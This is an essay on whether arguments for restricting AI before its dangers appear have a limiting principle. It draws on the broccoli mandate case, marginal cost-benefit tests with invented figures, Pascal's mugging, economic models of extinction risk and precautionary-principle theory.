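# Do arguments for restricting AI before its dangers appear have a limiting principle?

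## The argument for acting early and the demand for a limit

Many researchers and officials who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) hold that governments must restrict the technology before any sign of one appears. They fear, for example, that somebody will design an epidemic with a model's help, or that people will lose control of systems that pursue their own goals. Safety rules in older industries have often followed accidents, which regulators could study before writing the rules. Proponents of early restriction think regulators may not be able to wait for an accident with AI. Critics answer that a harm nobody has yet seen can justify almost any rule. They ask what would stop the same reasoning from supporting a licence this year, a ban the next, and then surveillance of every large computer.

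Proponents make a lead-time argument that governments must prepare or impose restrictions before dangerous AI exists, because building those restrictions will take longer than the warning allows. Both sides accept the underlying difficulty, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments will probably have to choose before they know what the systems can do, and waiting for more evidence could leave society vulnerable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier edition, which says that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while delay might make mitigation impossible if capabilities leap. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) makes the risk of haste more specific by warning that a weak or badly aimed rule can become entrenched.

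### The premises

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired that earlier edition, clearly states the argument in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He is answering people who see no need to regulate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats human experts at nearly any cognitive task, because it does not exist yet. He replies that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, while "legislation, regulatory bodies and treaties require many years, if not decades". With its unstated steps included, the argument runs as follows.

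1. Some of the harms may be irreversible. Extinction is the extreme case, but a smaller one is already familiar: once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot go back and fix a flaw that somebody finds later.
2. The warning may be short. Bengio recalls that before ChatGPT most AI researchers, himself included, did not expect its level of ability for decades, and he thinks AI that can do AI research might compress later steps into months.
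3. Safeguards take years to build. A legislature has to pass a law, an agency has to find staff who understand the technology, and a treaty needs rivals who can check on one another.
4. So governments must act before they have evidence of the harm itself.

The conclusion follows by subtraction. Suppose W years pass between the first clear sign of a danger and the harm, and a safeguard takes B years to build. If B is larger than W, a government that starts work at the first sign finishes B − W years too late. For example, if a treaty takes eight years and the first sign comes two years before the harm (invented figures), negotiations should have started six years before the first sign. The lateness matters because of premise 1. When people can undo a harm, a government can be late once, learn from it and do better.

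Critics sometimes miss that "evidence of the harm itself" is narrower than evidence in general. A proponent can point to signs of dangerous ability well short of a disaster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen. Such a model is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it, so evaluators need access before release. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real organisations' systems, which OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed, are also intermediate evidence of this kind. Such evidence is shaky, though, because tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves in the world, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Proponents take this as a reason to start sooner, but a critic can fairly reply that unreliable tests also produce false alarms.

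The subtraction concerns the time needed to build a safeguard, so it supports starting that work early, but it supports activating the safeguard early only where activation is itself slow. *Radical Optionality* starts from assumptions close to Bengio's, including a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and deep uncertainty about both its benefits and its risks. It recommends building government capacity and keeping options open, which is much less restrictive than a ban.

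The other feature, less comfortable for proponents, is that the subtraction leaves out what a safeguard costs and how many people it binds. If anything, it favours heavier measures, because a treaty among rivals takes longer to conclude than a disclosure rule takes to draft, so work on it has to start earlier. Somebody who reasons from lead time alone would begin with the most ambitious measure.

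### What a limiting principle is

A limiting principle is a rule, drawn from an argument's own reasons, that identifies further measures the argument does not justify. Lawyers often use the phrase, and a 2012 case shows what they mean.

The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to obtain health insurance or pay a penalty. The government argued that Congress could require this under its power to regulate interstate commerce because virtually everybody is or will be in the market for health care. At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Health and Human Services v. Florida* (2012), Justice Antonin Scalia observed that everybody has to buy food sooner or later too, and therefore "you can make people buy broccoli". Donald Verrilli, for the government, answered that people often cannot predict when they will need health care, and that patients who cannot pay are treated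 anyway at other people's expense, whereas shoppers who cannot pay do not get food. Scalia asked whether this was "a principled basis" for telling the cases apart, since one could also distinguish a case by the fact that the person concerned has blue eyes.

The follow-up matters because any two measures differ in some way, and a limiting principle needs a difference that bears on why the first measure was justified. Paul Clement, who argued for the states challenging the law, called the government's position "a theory without any limiting principle". In a recap quoted in Boston University's *The Supreme Court's Individual Mandate Oral Argument*, Wendy Mariner, a professor of health law, described much of the session as a search for a standard that would separate a power to require insurance from a power to compel other kinds of action. The government struggled to set such a limit on the commerce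 power. According to SCOTUSblog's page on *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, the Court eventually held that the commerce power did not authorise the mandate but that the taxing power did, so the government kept its law.

The blue-eyes test applies to AI with little adjustment. Anyone who proposes licensing only models above a certain size has to show that danger increases with size. If it does not, the threshold is arbitrary, and nothing in the argument prevents the next legislature from moving it.

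### Three charges that people confuse

Critics bring three charges against the lead-time argument, sometimes in the same breath, and each needs a different answer.

One objection is that nobody could ever falsify the argument. A year without a catastrophe does not count against a prediction that one will come later. Huw Price (2023), a philosopher, cites a newspaper article in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that reports critics' view that such claims "sound closer to a religion than research". The objection has some force against premise 1, because that premise concerns an event that could happen only once. It has much less force against the other premises, because we can look up how long statutes and treaties took and check how much warning anyone had of each new model's capabilities.

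Another objection is that the argument rests on a false premise. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that this does not require "drastic policy interventions". Others doubt that AGI is possible, or expect it only in the distant future. If these critics are right about the facts, there is little reason to start restricting AI, so the question of where restrictions should stop hardly comes up.

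The remaining objection, and the one that calls for a limiting principle, is that the argument proves too much. A critic can accept every premise and still object that the same premises support measures the proponent rejects or has not admitted to. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interviewer raised the objection with the AI safety researcher David Krueger, arguing that enforcing proposals that sound reasonable would in effect grant governments "extraordinary authority over information and private enterprise". Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), ask proponents to specify where they would draw the line.

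This charge also requires the critic to show that the premises justify the further measure and that the measure is unacceptable. A campaigner who openly wants a worldwide halt can accept that her argument leads to one, so the charge is a problem only for people who want something less.

Proponents often answer a different objection from the demand for a limit. Some critics compare the case for acting early to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake justifies acting on any probability, however small. Bengio replies that the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm, which is not small. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks the risk is negligible, but it doesn't settle whether a 5% risk justifies an audit or a halt. Similarly, Price holds that the worse a possible failure is, the lower the bar should be for taking the risk seriously, but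 this principle doesn't determine which law to pass.

### The measures in dispute

A few technical terms recur in the proposals. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, through an enormous amount of arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). An earlier US executive order set a reporting duty at 10^26 operations, more than anyone had used for any model up to then, as the legal-affairs site Lawfare explained at the time. A model has open weights when its developer releases the trained parameters, so anyone can run and modify it on their own machines.

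In rough order of reach, the measures are these:

1. Disclosure rules oblige developers to report what they have built, how they tested it and what has gone wrong.
2. Audits give outside examiners access to the models, so that the public need not rely on the developer's word.
3. Licensing requires a developer to get official approval before it trains or releases a frontier model, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft before it flies.
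4. Compute caps forbid any training run above a stated amount of training compute.
5. Limits on open weights forbid developers to publish the parameters of certain models, and so also bind everyone who would have run or adapted them.
6. Chip monitoring keeps track of the specialised processors that AI training needs, or builds controls into them so that they run only code which an agreed authority has approved.
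7. Limits on research restrict what scientists may study or publish, or where those who build frontier models may work.
8. A worldwide halt stops frontier development in every country and needs some means of checking that nobody has carried on.

The order of the list is debatable in places, partly because a measure's reach depends on its wording as well as its type. A light register of chip sales intrudes less than a licence that an official can refuse for any reason. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose most of the measures in the lower half of the list, but they regard the existing US export controls on chips as a modest step.

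The list does show that the premises alone do little to determine policy. In CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* (2023), Michael Frank argued that existential risk deserves attention even if it is small, citing as a comparison the $150 million a year that NASA was spending to find and track large asteroids. He proposed safety officers at large AI companies, professional certificates, some disclosures and tighter export controls. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues from the evidence dilemma for transparency, access for outside researchers and the reporting of adverse events, all of which would also supply the missing evidence. Bengio starts from much the same worry but discusses treaties and chips that run only approved code. He adds that a perfectly coordinated humanity could "just" avoid, anywhere on Earth, experiments with a non-trivial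 risk of creating uncontrolled AGI. These writers differ over costs, how well each measure would work and how bad things might get, and the lead-time argument does not address most of these questions.

### Limits in logic and limits in practice

The insurance case also helps clarify a distinction that the AI debate tends to blur. Justice Ginsburg (2012), in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, would have upheld the insurance mandate under the commerce power, and gave two quite different reasons why this would not justify a mandate to buy broccoli.

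Her first reason was a limit in logic, meaning that the reasons for one measure don't justify the further one. To defend a vegetable mandate as a way to cut health costs, a court would have to believe that people forced to buy vegetables would eat them, cook them in a healthy way, cut back on worse food and not cancel the benefit by sleeping badly or never exercising. The case for the insurance mandate didn't depend on such a series of assumptions. Her second reason was a limit in practice, meaning that institutions would stop the further measure even if the reasons allowed it. She called the democratic process a "formidable check" and noted that state governments have rarely imposed purchase mandates, though they undoubtedly have the authority to do so.

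The lead-time argument has some logical limits. Its premises do not support early restrictions on a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, because courts can order compensation afterwards. Nor do they support early restrictions where the warning is long or where officials could write the safeguard in a month. But these limits only determine which harms the argument covers. Once a harm is shown to be irreversible, sudden and slow to guard against, the premises do not rank the eight measures or rule any of them out, so a proponent who wants to stop at the third or fourth needs a further reason.

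Restrictions may be limited in practice because a parliament votes a bill down, a rival state refuses to sign an agreement, or an inspectorate lacks the money to inspect. Such limits can last for decades with no principle behind them, but one frightening event can remove them. They also don't answer the critic, because an advocate whose only assurance is that others will stop her has conceded that her argument has no limiting principle. Limits in the argument's logic change with the facts. If small models become able to do what only large ones could, the reason for exempting them no longer holds, and a consistent proponent will ask for more restrictions.

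Critics have to respect the distinction too. Ginsburg wrote that "[w]hen contemplated in its extreme, almost any power looks dangerous," and imagining a worldwide halt does not prove that an audit leads to one. A critic has to show either that the reasons for the audit are also reasons for the halt, or that the institutions that would enact the audit could not be relied on to refuse the halt.

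## Why high stakes alone justify anything, and what costs change

In its crudest form, the case for early restriction really does turn the reasons for an audit into reasons for a worldwide halt. Someone estimates the probability p of a catastrophe, multiplies it by the loss L, and supports a restriction whenever the product exceeds the restriction's cost C:

p × L > C

Suppose p is 1% and L is 8 billion lives, roughly everyone now alive. Their product, the expected loss, is 80 million lives. Any measure that costs less than the equivalent of 80 million lives then passes, however little it helps, because the formula has no term for the measure's benefit. Even a law requiring AI engineers to wear green hats would pass. The formula also applies to each measure separately, so eight measures that each cost the equivalent of 70 million lives would all pass, though together they would cost seven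 times the expected loss.

### Testing one measure at a time

The repair is to ask what the next measure adds. A government should adopt it only if

Δp × L > C + R

where Δp is the amount by which the measure lowers the probability of catastrophe, given the measures already in place, and R is the expected harm from any new risks the measure creates. A ban might hand the lead to a less careful country, for instance, or leave one government in sole control of the technology.

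An invented example shows the limit this test sets. The risk starts at 1%, L is 8 billion, and all costs are in lives or their equivalent. The costs are deliberately high because about 60 million people die every year, so a restriction that delays useful medicines even briefly could lead to millions of deaths.

| Next measure | Risk before | Risk after | Expected lives saved | C + R | Adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
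| Reporting and audits | 1.00% | 0.70% | 24 million | 1 million | Yes |
| Licensing | 0.70% | 0.50% | 16 million | 5 million | Yes |
| Compute cap | 0.50% | 0.40% | 8 million | 7 million | Yes |
| Worldwide halt | 0.40% | 0.35% | 4 million | 30 million | No |

The government stops after the compute cap. Under the bare formula, it would have proceeded to the halt, because 30 million is well below 80 million.

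If the starting risk rises to 10% and each measure still removes the same share of it, the halt saves 40 million lives in expectation, which is more than it costs, so the government adopts all four measures. At a starting risk of 0.1%, licensing saves only 1.6 million lives against a cost of 5 million, so the government adopts only reporting and audits. People who apply the same test can therefore support different measures because they disagree about the starting risk.

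The risks created by the halt matter just as much. In the table, 10 million of the halt's 30 million expected deaths come from a 1% chance that enforcing it starts a war that kills a billion people. If that chance is 3%, the expected deaths rise to 50 million, and the halt is not justified even when the AI risk starts at 10%.

The order in which a government considers the measures also affects the answer. Suppose the halt alone would bring the risk down to 0.35%. A government that considered it first would expect to save 52 million lives and lose 30 million, so it would adopt the halt. But the three lighter measures together save 48 million lives and lose only 13 million, which is a much better trade. Anyone who reasons from lead time alone, and so starts with the heaviest measure, is especially likely to miss this better option. The test works only if the government compares packages of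 measures or begins with the measures that lose the fewest lives.

Δp can even be negative. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this in his own name, gives an example of two countries racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). One of them believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival will rush regardless, a domestic ban raises the risk by ten percentage points, so it isn't justified, however small its other drawbacks. If the rival would hold back too, the ban lowers the risk by 40 points.

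High stakes alone won't necessarily make rivals hold back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race already under way in which the runner-up gets almost nothing and a catastrophe hits everyone. Because the loss from the catastrophe, L, appears in every racer's payoff, it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. In this model, a larger L gives governments more reason to intervene but gives the racers no more reason to slow down.

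The corrected test is a limiting principle, because an advocate who defends licensing by the expected loss it prevents has to judge the halt the same way. However, the limit depends on the estimates, so the test can fail if L is so large that every measure passes, or if nobody knows p and Δp well enough to use them.

### Very small chances of very large losses

Some people count the future lives that extinction would prevent as well as the lives it would end. If that makes L a million times larger, a measure that lowers the risk by one in a hundred million is worth 80 million lives, and ordinary costs hardly matter. Only R can then stop the process, because if a measure creates another risk of extinction, that risk is multiplied by the same L.

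In *Pascal's Mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned this kind of reasoning into a short comic dialogue. A mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward, produced by magic. Pascal doesn't believe him, but he maximises expected utility, meaning that he weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. He also regards 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000, with no upper limit. So whatever tiny probability he gives to the mugger's story, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make up for it, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

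Unlike Pascal's wager, the case needs no infinite quantities, as the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* explains, so one can't escape it by objecting that infinity breaks the arithmetic. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* also removes the magic. Its mugger, who wants only a free pint, relies on plausible facts about humanity's long future and the tiny but real chance that any everyday act will affect it.

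One response is to treat every probability below some cut-off as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of fifty-six would die within the day, a risk such a man ignores. But if 2,000 training runs share a 10% risk equally, each carries a risk of about one in 20,000, and a regulator who applied Buffon's rule to each run separately would ignore the whole 10%. Other responses keep the small probabilities and look for something to offset them. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility. One can also argue that keeping the wallet has a tiny chance of a fantastic reward too, and that Pascal has no reason to think this chance smaller than the one from handing it over.

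Economists met a similar problem in climate policy. In 2009 Martin Weitzman published what he called a dismal theorem, about disasters whose probability shrinks only slowly as they get worse. Suppose an extra loaf of bread is worth a hundred times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, ten thousand times as much at a hundredth, and so on, and that each further tenfold fall is a tenth as likely as the last. Then each worse case adds ten times as much as the one before to the expected value of saving a loaf for the future. The sum grows without limit, so society should apparently give up almost anything today to have slightly more in the worst futures. Tan cites the theorem as support for aggressive precaution under deep uncertainty.

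William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the probabilities fall slowly enough and the value of an extra loaf rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If consumption has a minimum above zero, or if death counts as a very large but finite loss, the sum is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again. So an advocate of restricting AI who accepts a finite L also accepts that some measures cost too much.

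These puzzles matter much less for someone who puts the risk at 10% than for someone who argues from one in a billion. A 10% risk is far above any proposed cut-off, and with 8 billion people alive it gives an expected loss of 800 million lives, not counting future people. But the corrected test uses Δp, the amount by which a measure lowers the risk. A campaigner who believes in a 10% risk, but supports a measure that would lower it by one in a billion because the future is so vast, is reasoning as Pascal did. The EA Forum entry compares efforts to reduce existential risk with voting, where each person's chance of changing the outcome is tiny and nobody calls it a mugging. That comparison is more useful to an individual deciding whether to join a campaign than to a legislature, which has to consider the effect of the whole measure.

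### What the economic models find

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones treats the loss from extinction as finite and asks how much risk of it a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, AI raises growth to 10% a year and brings a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption. At a yearly risk of 1%, the expected loss of life from running the AI for a year is therefore equivalent to 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain from growth, so society should go ahead. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is 12%, and society should stop at once.

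How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, and Jones finds that society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise about 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as income grows, and the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% for illustration.

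Jones's richer model instead has a single moment of danger, and he uses it to calculate the largest one-time risk worth taking. If growth rises from 2% to 10%, that risk is 35% for a coefficient close to 1, 4.9% for a coefficient of 2 and 1.9% for a coefficient of 3. Even infinite consumption, delivered immediately, raises the last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risks for those two coefficients are much higher, at 29% and 26.5%, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra income does. A proponent of restriction who uses the 4.9% figure should therefore explain why AI would make people richer but not healthier. Jones acknowledges that the model also leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer.

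In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was around 0.3% and the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

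In Jones's baseline, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this calculation. If he counts one future generation as large as the present one, the best spending level rises to 29.5% of GDP.

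Jones's model has a stopping point, which is a version of the corrected test. Its baseline willingness to pay, the value of the lives at stake in the removable part of the risk, is 60% of a year's GDP. Multiplying that by the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5) and by the number of years (10) gives 3. If the result is below 1, the right amount to spend is zero. That happens if the starting risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, which gives 0.3, or if spending is five times less effective, which gives 0.6. When Jones ran 10 million simulations with risks from zero to 2% and widely varying effectiveness, the right amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

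The effectiveness term separates his result from a more dramatic one in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) by Growiec and Prettner. They take a risk of about 1%, which they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and place at the very bottom of the range among experts, and find that society would still pay at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid it. This figure is a maximum price for complete safety, because it comes from comparing a world with the risk to a world with none. It does not justify any particular law, since no law on offer removes the whole risk.

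Neither of Jones's models covers restrictions very well. Safety research costs only money, whereas a ban on open weights takes something away from people who had no part in creating the danger, and a halt also gives up growth and medicines. His results make a good case for much larger safety budgets, but anyone using them to argue for a compute cap has to supply the cap's Δp and R.

Carlsmith weighs the costs of delay against its benefits. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would abolish both, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on which of the two one cares about. He thinks reductions of that size would be easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. Carlsmith also criticises allies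 who talk as if restraint were worth it at a risk of 1% or less, however slowly safety improves. He argues that how fast the risk falls matters more than how high it is, and cites a recent analysis by Bostrom that goes further. Counting only people now alive, Bostrom finds that even a 99% risk would generally justify a delay of no more than a few years.

Nobody knows that speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this uncertainty using judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75% if development runs at full speed. If safety research is productive enough, one policy in the model cuts this chance to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can both keep the monthly risk near 1% and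 limit the delay to a year. A government would have to choose between the two without having measured how productive safety research is.

### Whether governments can use such probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI. Insurers count past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory for AI. The third way is personal judgment, and forecasters' judgments differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0.25%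 and 12%, with a median of 3%. Forecasters with strong records on other questions had a median of 0.38%.

The spread is so wide that the corrected test is nearly useless for deciding where to stop. In the invented example, a starting risk of 0.25% justifies only reporting and audits. Licensing also passes at 0.38%, and the compute cap also passes at 3%. At 12%, the government adopts the worldwide halt.

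A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster estimates rare dangers accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who differs only in never going below 1%. Telling them apart would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. A forecaster who treats one-in-a-million dangers as one-in-a-hundred could therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction.

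In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who disclosed that she worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that everyone who recommends a policy relies on probabilities, whether or not they state them. Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", and they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Hickman asks by how much. Her question is fair, because a claim about the sign of Δp is no better supported than a claim about p. Her other main example is weaker, because Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for wars and elections. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and about 70% by 11 February 2022, two weeks before it happened, while some commentators were still ruling it out. But good forecasts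 of wars do little to show that anyone can forecast extinction.

A commenter on their essay added that policies should also do well if the risk turns out to be high. Another pointed out a problem for both sides. A government needs a baseline without intervention to know what its intervention would change. Climate scientists can describe one, but it's hard to say what a world without AI safety work would look like, because companies make their products controllable partly in order to sell them. Even a better forecast of p, the overall probability of doom, would not supply the Δp that the corrected test requires.

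Their worry about small risks also depends on the bare formula. They write that even a 1% risk of catastrophe would imply that governments should consider "draconian measures" such as stopping AI development. That follows only if stopping would remove enough of the risk, and create few enough new risks, to justify what would be lost. In the invented example, a 1% risk is far too small to justify a halt.

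Policymakers can still make some decisions with unreliable risk estimates. A doctoral researcher whom Gary Marcus quoted in his newsletter suggests starting from the decision and working backwards to the probability at which it would change. In the invented example, reporting and audits are worthwhile at any starting risk above about 0.04%, licensing above 0.31%, the compute cap above 0.88% and the halt above 7.5%. Nearly everyone in the 2022 tournament's middle range can therefore agree on audits without settling whether the risk is 0.25% or 12%. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want, policies that make sense across a range of estimates. The method helps least with a halt, because the threshold lies inside the range of expert opinion.

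### The case against waiting without limit

Critics who reject these probabilities usually propose waiting for better evidence, but proponents can ask for a limiting principle on waiting too. If it is reasonable to demand a little more evidence today, what would stop that from being reasonable every year until the catastrophe? Carlsmith directs this point at people who admit that humanity survives some realistic scenarios only by restraining AI development, but who oppose restraint anyway. He writes that their position for those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die". He asks people who think the danger is far-fetched what would change their minds, and what they would then support.

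In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell recall that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s also called for more evidence, which helped delay regulation. They argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some kinds of risk. They propose that governments begin with rules that produce evidence by making the risks of AI easier to identify and study. The analogy with tobacco has a weakness, since scientists had good data on deaths among smokers by the mid-1960s. A critic of AI regulation can say that we lack the kind of evidence about AI that people ignored about tobacco.

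Carlsmith's criticism doesn't justify any particular restriction, and he doesn't claim that it does. It applies to people who accept that restraint may be necessary but still won't prepare for it. It doesn't apply to people who think the scenarios are unrealistic, but they are relying on a low probability and must justify it, just as Narayanan and Kapoor demand that the other side justify its estimates. Carlsmith also accepts that the downsides of restraint may sometimes outweigh the benefits, even while a serious risk remains.

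Narayanan and Kapoor partly specify what evidence would change their minds. They think forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs or its performance on realistic tasks, can guide policy in a way that forecasts of extinction can't. They say that if they accepted a widely cited forecast of human-level AI before 2040, they would agree that managing the transition safely should be a global priority. They reject it because the forecasters defined human-level AI by exam results, which are weak evidence of what a system can do at work. So proponents of restrictions know what sort of evidence to look for, but not which milestone would justify a licence or whether any would justify a halt.

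## Tests of proportionality in regulation and law

Environmental and health regulators have long faced dangers whose probability nobody could estimate reliably. Governments often dismissed early warnings because nobody had proved a cause, as with asbestos and lung disease, and proof came too late to prevent much of the damage. The precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry", grew out of that experience. Regulators can use it to justify early restriction without first calculating the risk, and its supporters and critics have argued for decades about where it stops.

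### Weak and strong precaution

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, set out in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong form calls for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A group of scientists, lawyers, officials and activists endorsed it at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998.

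The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak form and rejects the strong one, which he takes to require regulation of any possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each creates some possible risk. His objection is not about the amount of regulation it would produce. A ban on nuclear power prevents reactor accidents but may lead power companies to burn more coal. Slow approval of medicines protects some patients from bad drugs, but others die waiting for good ones. Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks, partly because they mind a loss more than missing out on a benefit.

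A regulator who applied the strong form to AI would have to forbid training a powerful model, because people might lose control of it. The regulator would also have to forbid the ban, because the model might have helped cure a disease, or enforcing the ban might start a war.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, defenders of precaution reply that most versions of the principle apply only to severe harms and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, also defends shifting the burden of proof to firms, because this makes them research the dangers of what they sell. These replies work well for a pesticide but less well for AI, where both sides point to catastrophes. A developer also can't prove that a system will never escape control, so the choice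 of who bears the burden of proof nearly decides the case.

The weak form has the opposite problem. It rules out only one reason for refusing to act, so it is compatible with both an audit and a worldwide halt. Sunstein suggests refining it by matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might support only further research, somewhat stronger evidence a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls. This would limit what a government may do at any given time. But proponents of the lead-time argument reject this approach because they expect the evidence that would justify controls to arrive too late to build them.

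### Versions with limits built in

Some philosophers have tried to keep a demanding principle while restricting its use. Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), starts from maximin, a rule that selects the option with the least bad worst outcome. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, depending on luck, and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the option with the minimum of 6, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. That looks foolish, especially if the good outcome is 99% likely. Gardiner therefore allows maximin only under four conditions:

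1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
2. The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes considered are realistic.

Gardiner thinks these conditions explain why people buy insurance and why they should take precautions against climate change. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that the conditions fit our intuitions and argues that a handful of practices from navigation fit them better.

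For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of extinction forecasts is a good argument that condition 1 holds, though this works against their own position. Condition 2 is much harder to satisfy. A healthy person in a rich country might give up the benefits of advanced AI without much regret, but somebody with an untreatable disease would not. Condition 4 depends on whether extinction by AI is realistic, which has long been disputed.

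Gardiner's conditions limit when a government may use maximin, but not how far it may go once they hold. An audit makes extinction less likely but not impossible. The worst outcome is therefore the same with or without an audit, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. It does favour a worldwide halt, if the halt rules out extinction and its own worst outcome is less terrible.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Tokson argues that maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, justifies regulating AI despite the uncertainty. He praises California's SB 1047, then only a proposal, as a small step in the right direction. That praise is hard to justify by maximin, because a small step helps by making a catastrophe less likely, and maximin ignores likelihood. Tokson also accepts that a rule might be unjustified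 if the benefits it blocks outweigh the harms it prevents. This is a sensible limit, but it comes from cost-benefit analysis, which maximin was supposed to replace.

Other writers restrict the precautionary principle to the worst harms. Sunstein himself proposed a stronger version in 2005 that covers only catastrophes, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols's version has eight conditions, which define a catastrophe, the knowledge a government needs and the appropriate measures. These versions exclude minor harms, but extinction meets any definition of a catastrophe, so only the conditions on knowledge and appropriate measures can determine whether the principle justifies an audit or a halt.

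Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, does more to limit the measures themselves. He builds each version of the principle from a harm, a standard of evidence and a recommended precaution. One version, for example, recommends severely restricting any activity that could cause a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism. Proportionality usually means that a measure must suit its aim, restrict no more than necessary and be worth its cost. Steel uses the word for two narrower tests:

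- Consistency: a version of the principle may not condemn the precaution that it recommends.
- Efficiency: among the precautions that pass the consistency test, a government should choose the least costly.

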